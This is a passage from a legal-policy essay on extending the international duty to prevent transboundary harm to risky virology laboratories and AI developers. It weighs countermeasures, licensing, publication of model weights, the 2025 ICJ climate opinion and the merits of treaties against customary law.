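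Developing countries have had such worries since the 1970s. Handl recounts that the drafters at Stockholm in 1972 dropped a principle on giving other states prior information after Brazil objected, fearing that its neighbours would use the information to obstruct its development. Later that year the UN General Assembly endorsed the sharing of technical data about planned projects, on the understanding that it did not entitle other states to delay or impede them. The Rio Declaration of 1992 went further and called on states, in mandatory language, to assess serious environmental risks and to inform and consult the states at risk. Handl considers all three duties customary law today.

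The main reply to the worry about cost is that the standard of care varies with a state's capability. The seabed chamber that advised on deep-sea mining in 2011 held that the standard depends on the capability available to a state in the specific situation. Handl concludes that being a developing country does not by itself lower what the law expects. A government that has built an advanced virology institute can hardly use national poverty as an excuse when the institute's air filters fail, whereas one with a small hospital laboratory may only need to follow basic safety rules. The chamber also warned of "sponsoring States of convenience", which would attract mining companies by setting looser requirements. Laboratories and AI developers could seek out lenient governments in the same way.

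A variable standard makes the duty fairer to poor states, but it doesn't make a badly supervised laboratory safer. A state that cannot afford to oversee the most dangerous experiments can comply cheaply by refusing to license them, but that would exclude it from advanced science, as critics fear. The Committee wants rich states to fund research and training in poorer ones, and poorer states to ask for help when they need it. The duty to prevent does not itself oblige anyone to pay for another country's inspectors, so answering this part of the objection requires funding more than a different reading of the law.

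### Countermeasures and the fear of pretext

International law has no police force, and states often enforce their rights themselves. A state injured by another state's breach of an obligation may take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts intended to make the other state comply. Suppose a government never inspects a laboratory, and a virus escapes into a neighbouring country. The neighbour must first call on the government to comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. If the government refuses, the neighbour might bar the other country's airlines despite a treaty guaranteeing them landing rights.

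The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility require the neighbour's response to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and to end once the other state complies. They also bar the neighbour from using force or violating fundamental human rights.

A duty of diligence lets injured states take countermeasures in many more cases. A state is not normally responsible for what a private laboratory or a criminal gang does, but the duty makes its own failure to supervise or stop them a breach.

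Critics worry about countermeasures because the state taking them decides for itself, at least at first, whether a breach has occurred. Other states can easily check whether a government reported an outbreak within 24 hours, but not whether it took "all appropriate measures" to supervise an AI company, since experts disagree about what those measures are and a hostile government could always name one that was missing. A state that takes countermeasures over a breach that did not occur has itself broken the law, but a court may not rule on it for years, if ever. Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube in 1992 after Hungary had abandoned its share of a joint dam project, and the ICJ did not rule until 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate.

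Countermeasures also favour powerful states. A large economy can seriously harm another country by suspending an aviation or trade agreement with it, but a small island state that suspended such an agreement with the United States would mainly hurt itself.

The worry is weaker before an accident than after one. States that have suffered no injury can complain of a breach of the climate obligations, and perhaps of a careless laboratory too, but the International Law Commission left open whether they may also take countermeasures. When a laboratory endangers all countries alike and nothing has escaped, it is doubtful that any of them may do more than protest and bring legal claims.

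Powerful states can also put pressure on a state that has breached no obligation. They can cut aid, or stop selling it advanced chips if no treaty obliges them to sell. If the state breached the duty, they could also suspend obligations they owe to it, and the duty would give them a respectable reason for doing so. The duty would not make it lawful to bomb a laboratory or a data centre, but some governments already claim a right to use force against armed groups in countries that are "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Critics can reasonably fear that a similar argument would begin with an accusation of poor diligence.

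In the climate case, small island states wanted a broad reading of the law and the largest emitters resisted it, which is evidence that a broad duty does not mostly serve strong states. Such a duty would give weak states a legal argument for demanding that a powerful neighbour regulate its AI companies, even if they could never force it to.

States could reduce the danger of pretext by basing accusations on failures that outsiders can verify, such as the lack of any licensing law or risk assessment. Foster proposes that a state shows a lack of due regard for future generations if it pursues a course that will not avoid "manifestly excessive adverse impacts" on them. A similar threshold might also help here by limiting countermeasures to cases of gross failure, but existing law does not clearly impose one.

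### Licensing a more transmissible virus

Suppose a university asks its government for permission to modify a bird flu virus so that it spreads through the air between mammals. The researchers hope to learn which mutations to look for in the wild. The table lists the measures that due diligence could require, from lightest to heaviest, and how each affects freedom of research.

| Measure | What the government does | Effect on freedom of research |
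|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Has independent experts estimate the chance of escape and the likely spread abroad before work begins | Causes cost and delay |
| Licence | Sets conditions on containment, training and the reporting of accidents | Limits how the work is done; usually easy to justify |
| Inspection | Checks that the laboratory keeps to the conditions, and can suspend the work | Small, if inspectors examine safety and not findings |
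| Notice | Tells other states and the World Health Organization about the risk and the safeguards, but not the method | Small |
| Change of method | Requires a weakened strain or a harmless substitute | Limits the choice of methods; needs specific reasons |
| Refusal | Forbids the experiment | Limits content; needs strict justification |
| Limits on publication | Withholds some or all of the results | Limits the right to publish; needs strict justification |

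Every measure that restricts researchers needs a legal basis and must be proportionate. The government can show that assessment, licensing, inspection and notice requirements are proportionate by pointing to the possible death toll and the modest burden on researchers. It needs a more specific justification to make them use a different method, because the Committee counts the choice of methods as part of their freedom. The strict burden of justification applies when the government forbids them to investigate the question at all.

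Whether a ban passes the test of the least restrictive measure depends on how the government defines its aim. Suppose ordinary precautions leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape each year, and better containment would cut it to 1 in 100,000. If the aim is to reduce the risk to a tolerable level, better containment may be enough, and a ban would then fail the test. Only a ban would achieve the aim of removing the risk entirely, but the government would then have to defend that aim, which would rule out a good deal of ordinary medical research.

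Refusing to license an experiment is easiest to defend if a weakened strain would answer the same question, or if the laboratory cannot meet the licence conditions. In those cases the duty to other states and the right to science support the same decision. They conflict when the experiment is dangerous, has no safer substitute and might lead to a valuable vaccine. The duty then requires the government to count foreign deaths when it decides, but doesn't settle the decision in advance.

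Governments have already had to decide whether to control the publication of research. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing how his team had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. He applied under protest, received the licence and published the full paper. Withholding funding is milder than restricting publication. The United States paused new federal funding for some such experiments from 2014 to 2017, which left scientists free to look for other funders.

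### Publishing the weights of an AI model

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of an AI model that testers have found can break into hospital networks. If the duty covers software at all, the same measures apply, but most have to come before release, because a government cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas it can shut a careless laboratory.

The assessment would cover what the model can do, how easily users could remove its safeguards, and how much it adds beyond models anyone can already download. Inspection would mean letting government testers examine the model. A licence might require the company to remove the dangerous ability first, or to offer the model only through its own servers, where it can monitor use and cut off attackers. The government could also warn other states about the weaknesses the model exploits, so that hospitals have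 time to repair them.

A ban on publishing the weights would need the strongest justification. UNESCO recommends that governments encourage researchers, whoever employs them, to publish their data, methods and software along with their results. The company could therefore argue that a ban restricts scientific communication. The government could answer that the weights are more a tool than a finding, and that the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights accepts precaution more readily for applications than for research. This answer is fairly strong if the company may still publish a paper on its methods and give vetted researchers access to the model. It is weak if equally capable weights are already public, because a ban would then burden researchers without making hospitals much safer.

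A ban would also hurt developing countries most. Their universities and firms may be unable to train such a model, and free weights let them study and adapt one without depending on a foreign company's servers. The Committee wants states to share the benefits of science with developing countries, so a government that restricts release would have a better case if it offered them supervised access. But those countries' hospitals may also be the least able to withstand an attack, which would give their governments a reason to support the restriction.

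## The objection that new duties should come from treaties, not judges

A lawyer can want strict international rules for virology laboratories and AI developers and still oppose extending the law of transboundary harm to them. Critics who take this position think governments should write such rules in a treaty, and judges should not derive them from a duty that grew out of disputes over smoke and rivers. They question the legitimacy of new duties created by judges, because states make international law by consenting to it. They also doubt that courts are competent to regulate these technologies, since a court cannot work out safety limits for an industry or send inspectors into it. Finally, they fear that governments would ignore a court they think has gone too far.

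The legitimacy objection depends on whether judges who apply the duty to prevent transboundary harm to a new danger are interpreting existing law or making new law. If they are interpreting existing law, states have already consented to it. The best test so far is the climate opinion of July 2025, in which the International Court of Justice applied the duty to a problem that nobody had in mind when the tribunal decided the Trail Smelter case.

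### Finding law and making it

In the United Nations text, the Court limited the General Assembly's first question to identifying states' existing obligations and said that it could not get ahead of the legislator.

Mayer observes that the Court deduced the climate duty from more general duties in its earlier cases. This reasoning did not require evidence that states had accepted a customary duty about greenhouse gases in particular. Verfassungsblog's *When Custom Binds All States* (2025), which welcomes the opinion, notes that the Court carefully examined state practice and *opinio juris* in many earlier rulings. This time it gave only a very short proof that the duty exists and cited its own case law.

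According to Columbia Law School, the Court combined existing law more than it reinvented it. Lang and Koecke, in *Rising to the Occasion*, also defend the Court but write that it "expanded" the customary rule and "broadened its scope". Both descriptions can be right. Deducing a specific duty from a general one adds no new law, but the Court had to decide how broadly to state the general duty, and it chose a version that several large emitters had disputed. A government that sincerely believed in 2024 that it had no customary duty to limit emissions learned a year later that it did.

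Thomas Burri (2025), in *The ICJ's Opinion on Climate Change*, measured how many governments had wanted this result. His team at the University of St. Gallen coded more than 10,000 pages of submissions. Roughly 80% of participants thought the duty applied, the climate treaties did not displace other law, and the ordinary rules on state responsibility were relevant. About 12% took the opposite view. Burri concludes that the Court took a "majoritarian approach" and notes that it repeatedly referred to what "most participants" thought. The majority were largely developing countries and small island states, while the states in the minority have about half the world's population.

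Support for a rule of customary law is measured by governments, not population, so 80% is respectable support. But the governments were answering a question about the climate, and no comparable set of submissions exists on laboratory leaks or AI. A court that extended the duty to either would have much less evidence of what states accept. For AI, it would also need to start from something broader than the environmental duty.

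Burri finds less support for another part of the opinion, the human right to a clean and healthy environment. Only 47% of participants said international law already made this right binding, and 24% said it did not. The Court cited a 2022 General Assembly resolution, which passed with 161 votes, as evidence that states accept the right. Burri suspects that many governments voted for the resolution because they trusted it would not bind them. Lang and Koecke think the passages on this right have the weakest legal basis in the opinion. In their view, the Court should confirm a broad consensus among states rather than try to lead one.

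If judges treat non-binding texts as evidence of binding law, governments may become more careful about agreeing to them. Burri thinks states may similarly hesitate to endorse a scientific consensus in an intergovernmental decision, now that the Court has treated 1.5°C as the Paris Agreement's agreed goal. The Court did so partly because scientists supported that goal, although the treaty's text also mentions 2°C and China, Russia and Britain had read it less strictly. Such caution would be a problem for AI, where most of what governments have agreed on safety is in voluntary principles and joint statements.

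### What individual judges wrote

Judge Georg Nolte accepted the customary duty but, according to Mayer, rejected the idea that a court could draw "fixed quantitative mitigation obligations" from it alone, because the court would then have "to engage in climate policy". In Nolte's view, the climate treaties give substance to the general duty. By the same reasoning, a judge might say that a state must supervise its AI developers carefully, but could not deduce a limit on the computing power used to train a model. The judge would also have no detailed treaties on AI to fill the gap.

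Judge Xue Hanqin, whose book on transboundary damage supplied some of Young's criteria, complained that the Court had altered what states agreed to in the climate treaties. The treaties distinguish between developed and developing countries, but the Court placed states on a spectrum, so that a country's obligations grow as it becomes richer. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, reports that Xue thought this distorted the foundations of the treaty regime. Burri adds that it leaves China somewhere between the two groups, with a clear duty to cut emissions. Xue's complaint shows that even when governments negotiate a treaty, judges may later read it in a way that some of the parties did not expect.

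Judge Peter Tomka objected to a passage on countries that rising seas may submerge. The Court gave little reasoning for its statement that a state which lost its territory would not necessarily cease to be a state. Tomka thought the Court "could have taken a more prudent approach", according to *A landmark climate verdict* by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

Other judges wanted the Court to go further. Judge Dalveer Bhandari thought that the right to a healthy environment was already customary law and that the Court should have said so. Judge Dire Tladi found the Court inconsistent about obligations owed to all states. In its 2024 opinion on the occupied Palestinian territory, the Court had attached special consequences to breaches of such obligations, including a duty on other states not to recognise the resulting situation. In 2025 it attached no such consequences and, in Tladi's view, did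 not explain why. Judges who develop law case by case are more likely to be inconsistent than negotiators who draft a whole treaty at once.

### How governments received the opinion

Vanuatu, which had led the campaign for the opinion, then asked the General Assembly to endorse it. IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* reports that on 20 May 2026 the Assembly rejected two amendments and adopted the resolution by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against it.

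The resolution is not binding, but Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) treats it as states affirming what they believe the law requires. China and Canada both voted in favour, according to E&E News' *UN climate resolution passes despite US opposition*. Their votes are the most telling because both had questioned before the Court whether the customary duty covered the climate. So even if the Court went beyond what states had accepted, many of them have since accepted its opinion.

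However, the vote is weaker evidence than it seems from the tally. Newswav's *UN General Assembly backs world court climate ruling, US among nations opposing* reports that negotiators had significantly altered Vanuatu's January draft. Some governments may again have voted for a text because it was not binding. India, Turkey, Qatar and Nigeria abstained, according to ThePrint. India's delegate, Petal Gahlot (2026), expressed the preference for treaties in *Adoption of the Resolution on the International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion*, pointing to the climate treaties as the framework that states had agreed on.

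The United States was much blunter. Tammy Bruce, its deputy representative, said before the vote that the resolution called on states to comply with "so-called obligations" based on non-binding conclusions on which governments disagreed. She also said that the resolution "amplifies legal errors" in the opinion and that there was no basis for asking the Secretary-General to report on the legal issues. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) describes an American campaign to make Vanuatu withdraw the text.

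The United States may be exempt from the duty as a persistent objector, but only if it objected while the rule was forming. Its objections of 2024 and 2026 came too late if the duty already covered the climate when the Court declared it in general terms in 1996, but they may have come in time if the Court made a new rule in 2025. Critics who accuse the Court of making law therefore help the United States avoid it, and proponents have a practical reason to insist that the law is old. A government that wants to stay outside a future duty on AI has a reason to start objecting now.

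### Whether states turn away

Burri calls the opinion a gamble that may push large emitters to act, or may turn them further away from climate law and perhaps from international law in general. So far there is little sign of the first result. Shana Tabak (2026) wrote in April, in *What Impact for the ICJ’s Ambitious Climate Case*, that concrete policy advances had been limited. National courts have done more with it. Internazionale notes that some have cited the opinion, including the Dutch court that found the Netherlands was doing too little to protect people on the Caribbean island of Bonaire.

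There is also little evidence that the opinion has driven states away. The United States announced its second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2025, six months before the Court issued the opinion, so the opinion cannot have caused it.

Older cases give the fear of backlash more support. France continued its nuclear tests in the Pacific despite the Court's 1973 interim order, and in January 1974 it withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. The United States did the same in 1985, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case over the Contra rebels. Both disputes concerned a named state's military policy. In the climate opinion, the Court named no offenders and left the responsibility of individual states to later cases, a restraint that Lang and Koecke praise. A general opinion on AI might provoke just as little defiance, though partly because it would demand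 nothing specific of anyone.

The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, also have little left to withdraw from, because neither accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. The General Assembly can still request an advisory opinion against their wishes, but they would probably disregard it, as the United States has done with the climate opinion.

Damage to diplomacy may be the more serious risk. Lang and Koecke report that Daniel Bodansky and Susan Biniaz, two American specialists in climate law, fear that the opinion could have a chilling effect on negotiations. Diplomats often reach agreement by choosing words that each side can read in its own way. The Paris Agreement says that each party's successive climate plans "will" become more ambitious, a softer word than "shall", and some governments believed this left the content of the plans to them. The Court held that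 the provision was a requirement. Governments that expect judges to treat soft wording as binding may insist on weaker wording or refuse to sign. Other critics thought the Court far too timid. Mario Prost called the opinion "weak" and full of omissions. Lang and Koecke reply that judges cannot overcome a legal system based on consent.

### Limits and inspectors

The *Trail Smelter* arbitration, from which the duty descends, is partial evidence against the complaint that courts cannot handle technical questions. After more than two years of tests, the arbitrators set an hourly limit on the smelter's sulphur emissions, which varied with the season and the weather. But two governments had asked them to do this, given them scientists and agreed to obey the result, and they had only one plant to study. Their success is therefore a better argument for giving a tribunal such powers by treaty than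 for expecting a court to claim them for itself.

Nobody has yet settled what a limit on AI should measure. On 30 November 2026, according to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days, in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier", that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If two of the leading developers disagree about what to measure, judges are unlikely to be able to derive a threshold from a duty of reasonable care. But they could still find that a government had not been diligent if it had set no limits and commissioned no tests.

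Inspection is even further beyond a court's reach, because it requires staff, money and a right of entry. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, therefore proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would enforce a few prohibitions, most obviously on weaponised AI and on AI that nobody can contain, and leave most regulation to states. Chesterman concludes from nuclear history that good norms are "necessary but not sufficient" for effective regulation.

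That history also shows how long the treaty route can take. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to work out how to eliminate atomic weapons while sharing the peaceful uses of atomic energy. A few months later, the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international body that would control everything from raw materials to power plants, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed instead that states receive help with peaceful uses if they gave up seeking a bomb. The agency was created in 1957, eleven years after the first resolution, and by then the Soviet Union and Britain had also tested nuclear weapons.

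### The record of treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. States negotiated a verification protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats. The parties set up another working group in 2022. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system, but the Convention still has no inspectors.

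The Pandemic Agreement took about three and a half years to negotiate, even though talks began during a pandemic. It cannot open for signature until governments finish an annex on how they will share samples of dangerous pathogens and what vaccines and medicines they will get in return. They missed their May 2026 target for finishing the annex. The Agreement will then need sixty ratifications. The United States has meanwhile left the World Health Organization.

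Even a non-binding text on pandemics has become hard to agree on. Governments had planned to adopt a political declaration by consensus on 25 September 2026, but the United States and a few others objected. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) reports that the declaration passed on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against. A majority that large could write a treaty, but it could not make the United States join.

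The Council of Europe's AI convention was quicker, taking about two years to draft and finishing in May 2024. It needs only five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council members. This low threshold helps with speed but does nothing to bring in the states that matter most. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden, but a signature does not oblige it to carry out the convention. The convention also sets no technical limits.

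A global treaty with strict limits on AI would need American support, which the current government has shown little sign of giving. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Trump had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although he conceded that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. Earlier that month, he had said he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.

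Many people in the industry want more than that. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. It would also make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

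Much of Amodei's plan resembles the assessment and prior authorisation requirements in the 2001 Articles. If Congress passed a law based on the plan, the United States would have a good argument that it had been diligent, without admitting that it owed other countries anything.

### Custom in the years before a treaty

Proponents reply that the treaty record is the best argument for the duty, because governments may take decades to agree on a treaty and the state with the most dangerous activity may never join. Customary law would still bind that state, as it binds the United States on climate change outside the Paris Agreement. Lucas Carlos Lima, writing for IISD, argues that negotiators must now work within legal baselines whether or not their states are parties to the treaties. IDOS's *A tool for turbulent times?* describes the opinion as an addition to diplomacy, not a substitute for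 it.

Katalin Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, applies the duty to prevent transboundary harm to solar radiation modification, which has no treaty of its own. This technology would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight into space, for instance off particles that aircraft would keep spraying into the upper atmosphere. It might disrupt the monsoon or damage the ozone layer, and if the spraying stopped suddenly, temperatures would rise quickly. One country could start on its own and affect every other country. Sulyok finds that the duty could apply in three ways, each with different consequences for a later treaty.

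- **A ban.** A state may not deploy the technology unless it can rule out significant harm abroad. Negotiators could not use a treaty among some states to relax this duty towards the others.
- **Safeguards.** A state may go ahead if it meets certain conditions, such as caution, openness and an environmental assessment. Negotiators would have to turn these conditions into precise standards.
- **Control of side effects.** A state may go ahead and need only take reasonable steps to limit the damage. A treaty might then mostly settle who pays for it.

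Sulyok rejects the reading that only controls side effects, because it neglects the duty's purpose, which is to prevent harm. She thinks there are strong arguments that the duty makes deployment unlawful. These arguments are stronger for solar radiation modification than for laboratories or AI, because a state that sprays particles is deliberately changing everyone's weather, whereas one that licenses a laboratory is trying to avoid an escape. For ordinary risky activities such as laboratory work, the 2001 Articles best fit the safeguards reading, since they let a state proceed if it takes appropriate measures.

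But Sulyok warns that safeguards depend on further work to set standards, which is slow, may need consensus and can weaken the limits. Her example is the Council of Europe's AI convention, which left the more detailed requirements to a handbook that was still under negotiation when she wrote. This matters for critics of the courts, because states that sign a treaty on AI may still have to do most of the technical work.

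Her most useful point for the extension is that a treaty cannot take away the rights of states that have not agreed to it. Treaties and custom rank equally, so states can usually agree to depart from a customary rule among themselves. If the United States and China concluded a treaty with lenient safety rules for their AI companies, each could give up its own claims against the other. But if the customary duty covers AI, a state outside the treaty, such as Kenya, could still complain that following the treaty was not enough.

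States could also try to change the custom itself, but they would need support from the countries that would suffer the harm, and Sulyok doubts they would get it. In February 2024, African governments opposed even a Swiss proposal at the UN Environment Assembly for more research on solar radiation modification, and Switzerland withdrew it.

All this assumes that the duty covers the technology. That is settled for harm to the weather or the ozone layer, but not for most harm done by AI.

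### Whether a vague duty delays negotiation

Some opponents argue that a general duty could itself delay a treaty, because a government that dislikes inspections could use the duty as an excuse to say no treaty is needed.

The history of the 2001 Articles gives this objection some support. Governments keep postponing a decision on a convention. Malaysia's view that a general duty binds them in the meantime is legally correct, but it also suits governments that are in no hurry to agree on a treaty.

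But the wider record mostly points the other way. In the two decades after they accepted responsibility for environmental harm abroad at Stockholm, states concluded treaties on air pollution, the ozone layer, the climate and biodiversity. The lack of an agreed duty has not produced treaties either. When the United States rejected inspections of biological facilities in 2001, it cited secrecy and doubts that inspections would work, and did not need a customary duty as an excuse. In the climate case it resisted both a broad duty and stricter readings of the treaties, which suggests that it objected to the constraint, whatever its legal source.

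A vague duty can encourage negotiation, because governments may prefer a treaty they have written to a standard that a judge will apply later. The climate opinion strengthened this incentive by letting compliance with the climate treaties count in a state's favour. A country that hosts AI developers would have reason to want a treaty that offered similar protection, if it took the duty seriously. But the incentive is weak for a government that does not expect to face a court.

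Mayer worries that the Court's statements about diligence are so general that governments on opposite sides can quote them against each other, which could impede climate negotiations. In talks on AI, one government could say that voluntary testing satisfies due diligence and another that only licensing does, and both would claim that existing law supports them. The duty would give negotiators a shared starting point, but they would also have to argue about what it already requires.

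### What each route can deliver

| | The duty to prevent, applied by courts | A treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical thresholds | Almost none in advance; judges can assess whether a state's own rules were reasonable | Can set them and let experts update them, but often leaves the detail until later |
| Inspection | Only by the state of origin | By international inspectors, if the parties allow it |
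| Compensation | Only if the state was careless and its carelessness caused the harm | Can require payment without proof of carelessness |
| Speed | Applies at once, if it applies at all; an authoritative ruling takes years | Usually takes years to negotiate and ratify |
| Coverage | All states except persistent objectors | Only states that join |

For victims of an accident, the main difference between a treaty and a judge-made duty would be compensation. Under the duty to prevent, a state that supervised its laboratory properly owes nothing, even if millions of people die. The Space Liability Convention of 1972, by contrast, makes a state that launches an object liable for any damage the object does on the ground, however careful the state was. Canada relied on that convention after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over its north in 1978, and the Soviet Union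 eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars. No court could create such a scheme for AI or virology by interpreting a duty of reasonable care.

Custom's speed advantage over treaties is smaller than it looks. The student campaign that led to the climate opinion began in 2019, the General Assembly requested the opinion in March 2023, and the Court delivered it in July 2025. The process took more than six years, longer than the negotiations for either the Pandemic Agreement or the Council of Europe's convention. States can also conclude treaties quickly after a shock. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents was in force by the end of October. But waiting for a shock is a poor plan when the first accident might be catastrophic.

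A duty that binds every state matters more for biology than for AI. Laboratories in many countries can do dangerous work with viruses, so a treaty that left out a few of those countries would leave a serious gap, which a universal duty would help to fill. The most capable AI systems come mainly from companies in the United States and China, so a treaty between those two governments would cover most of the current danger without relying on customary law. But they are also the governments that a court would find hardest to influence if they declined to negotiate one.
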